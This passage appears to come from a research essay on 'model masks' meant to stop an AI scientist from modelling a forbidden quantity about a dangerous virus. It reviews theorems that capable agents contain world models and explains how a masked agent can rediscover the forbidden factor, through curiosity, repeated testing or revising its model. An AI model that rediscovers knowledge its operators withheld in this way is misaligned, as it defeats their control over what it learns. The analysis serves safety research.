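The overseer may also limit the wrong quantity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dangerous virus dies when it dries out, and a 50% chance that it survives by one of four equally likely mechanisms. The total entropy is 2 bits. If the agent learns that the virus survives, the entropy is still 2 bits, because the four mechanisms remain equally likely. A rule that at least 2 bits of uncertainty must remain would therefore let the agent learn the fact that matters most to someone building a weapon. A limit on the expected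 gain would catch this case, because learning that the virus dies would remove all the uncertainty, which makes the average gain 1 bit.

All of this assumes a sound way to assign probabilities to unfinished calculations. The theory of logical induction solves much of this problem, but as Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem*, it still doesn't make clear how an agent should update on the results of its computations.

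### Must a capable agent model F?

Even if designers could build a model mask, the agent might need F to do its job. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result of this kind for an agent that makes a decision based on partial observations. They assume that the decision doesn't affect the surroundings that determine the agent's reward, and that the best decision depends on those surroundings. They also assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to its surroundings, such as someone shifting a variable or fixing it at some value, provided it knows which change occurred.

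They show that for almost all such problems, the agent's decisions under all these changes determine an approximate causal model. This model covers every variable that influences the agent's reward, including through the evidence the agent uses. When the agent's performance falls slightly short, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

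In the original virus example, suppose that a shared shell protein determines how long each virus survives and that the agent is rewarded only for its answers about P, which it bases on clean tests. The protein influences the reward, but F doesn't, because it is another effect of the same cause. Under the theorem, a robust agent must then model the protein but need not model F. If the agent has to estimate P from wastewater, F influences the evidence, so a robust agent must model F too. The theorem applies only loosely here, since it concerns quantities that vary from case to case and these survival times are fixed. Operators can also weaken the requirement by not asking the agent to cope with changes in the forbidden domain. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have a less complete causal model.

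Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, with fixed rules and with every state reachable from every other. The agent's choices must be deterministic. On any goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another, with

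error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent is given either-or goals, and p is inferred from the options it chooses. In a later version, from *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the agent bets on whether a transition will happen more than k times in n attempts. The value of k at which the agent changes its bet shows how likely it thinks the transition is.

If an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, an observer can estimate a 50% probability from its choices to within 7.5 percentage points (own working). For a 1% probability, the guaranteed margin of error is 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a limited horizon need not learn rare transitions. They also prove that an agent good only at immediate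 goals need not have learned any of these probabilities.

In their experiments, agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still recover a good model from the agents' choices, and it was more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random, although random choices make the recovered model less accurate.

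Under these results, how much of the world an AI scientist must model depends on the tasks it must be competent at. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) finds that success on a limited set of tasks implies only a partial world model, covering the actions that those tasks involve. Nayebi argues more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If no permitted task depends on F, an agent can perform all of them perfectly without a model of F.

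If some permitted tasks do depend on F, Nayebi's theorem gives the minimum performance an agent loses by not modeling F. Suppose the agent must predict a test that is positive 90% of the time if the dangerous virus survives drying and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and that both cases are equally common. An agent that can distinguish the cases is right 90% of the time, and one that can't is right only 50% of the time, a relative loss of 44%. If a tenth of the permitted tasks are like this and the rest don't depend on F, the average loss is 4.4%. An agent that must perform within 4% of the best therefore has to model F, even if its operators use a mask meant to prevent that, but it wouldn't have to if they accepted a loss of 5%.

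The theorems give only the minimum that an agent must learn. An agent whose tasks never require F may learn it anyway, and Richens and colleagues warn that their method can underestimate what an agent knows. For example, an agent may have a good world model but plan badly, so its choices don't reveal the model.

### Ignorant but curious

Some masks erase F from the agent's world model, but the agent may still know that the dangerous virus exists and that its survival time is unknown. If its reward counts information about F, erasure increases its incentive to learn F. Suppose the agent has tested the third virus, which survives exactly as long as the dangerous one. A second test would be worth 0.42 bits. If operators erase what the agent learned from the first test, the second is worth 1.16 bits again, and if they erase it every time, the agent can keep earning 1.16 bits by rediscovering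 F. Under a reward mask, rediscovering F earns nothing directly, but F again becomes useful for interpreting wastewater.

Other masks remove the incentive to investigate F by leaving F out of the agent's world model and treating all its effects as noise. An information-seeking agent then has no more reason to investigate those effects than to watch the detuned television, but it becomes falsely confident about P, as in the wastewater example.

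This lasts only as long as the agent can't revise its world model. An agent that treats F as new noise in each test expects repeated wastewater results to have a variance of 1.25, but the actual variance is 0.25 because F doesn't change between tests. An agent that checks its predictions will notice the difference, and one that is free to add hypotheses will probably add an unknown factor that is the same in every test. It can then be curious about F again, even without a name for it. This is why Yudkowsky's definition requires an AI that neither models the excluded part nor wants to.

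An agent that has no concept of F also can't help keep F secret. It can't tell which of its findings about the harmless virus would reveal something about the dangerous one, so someone who has a model of F must check its reports before publication.
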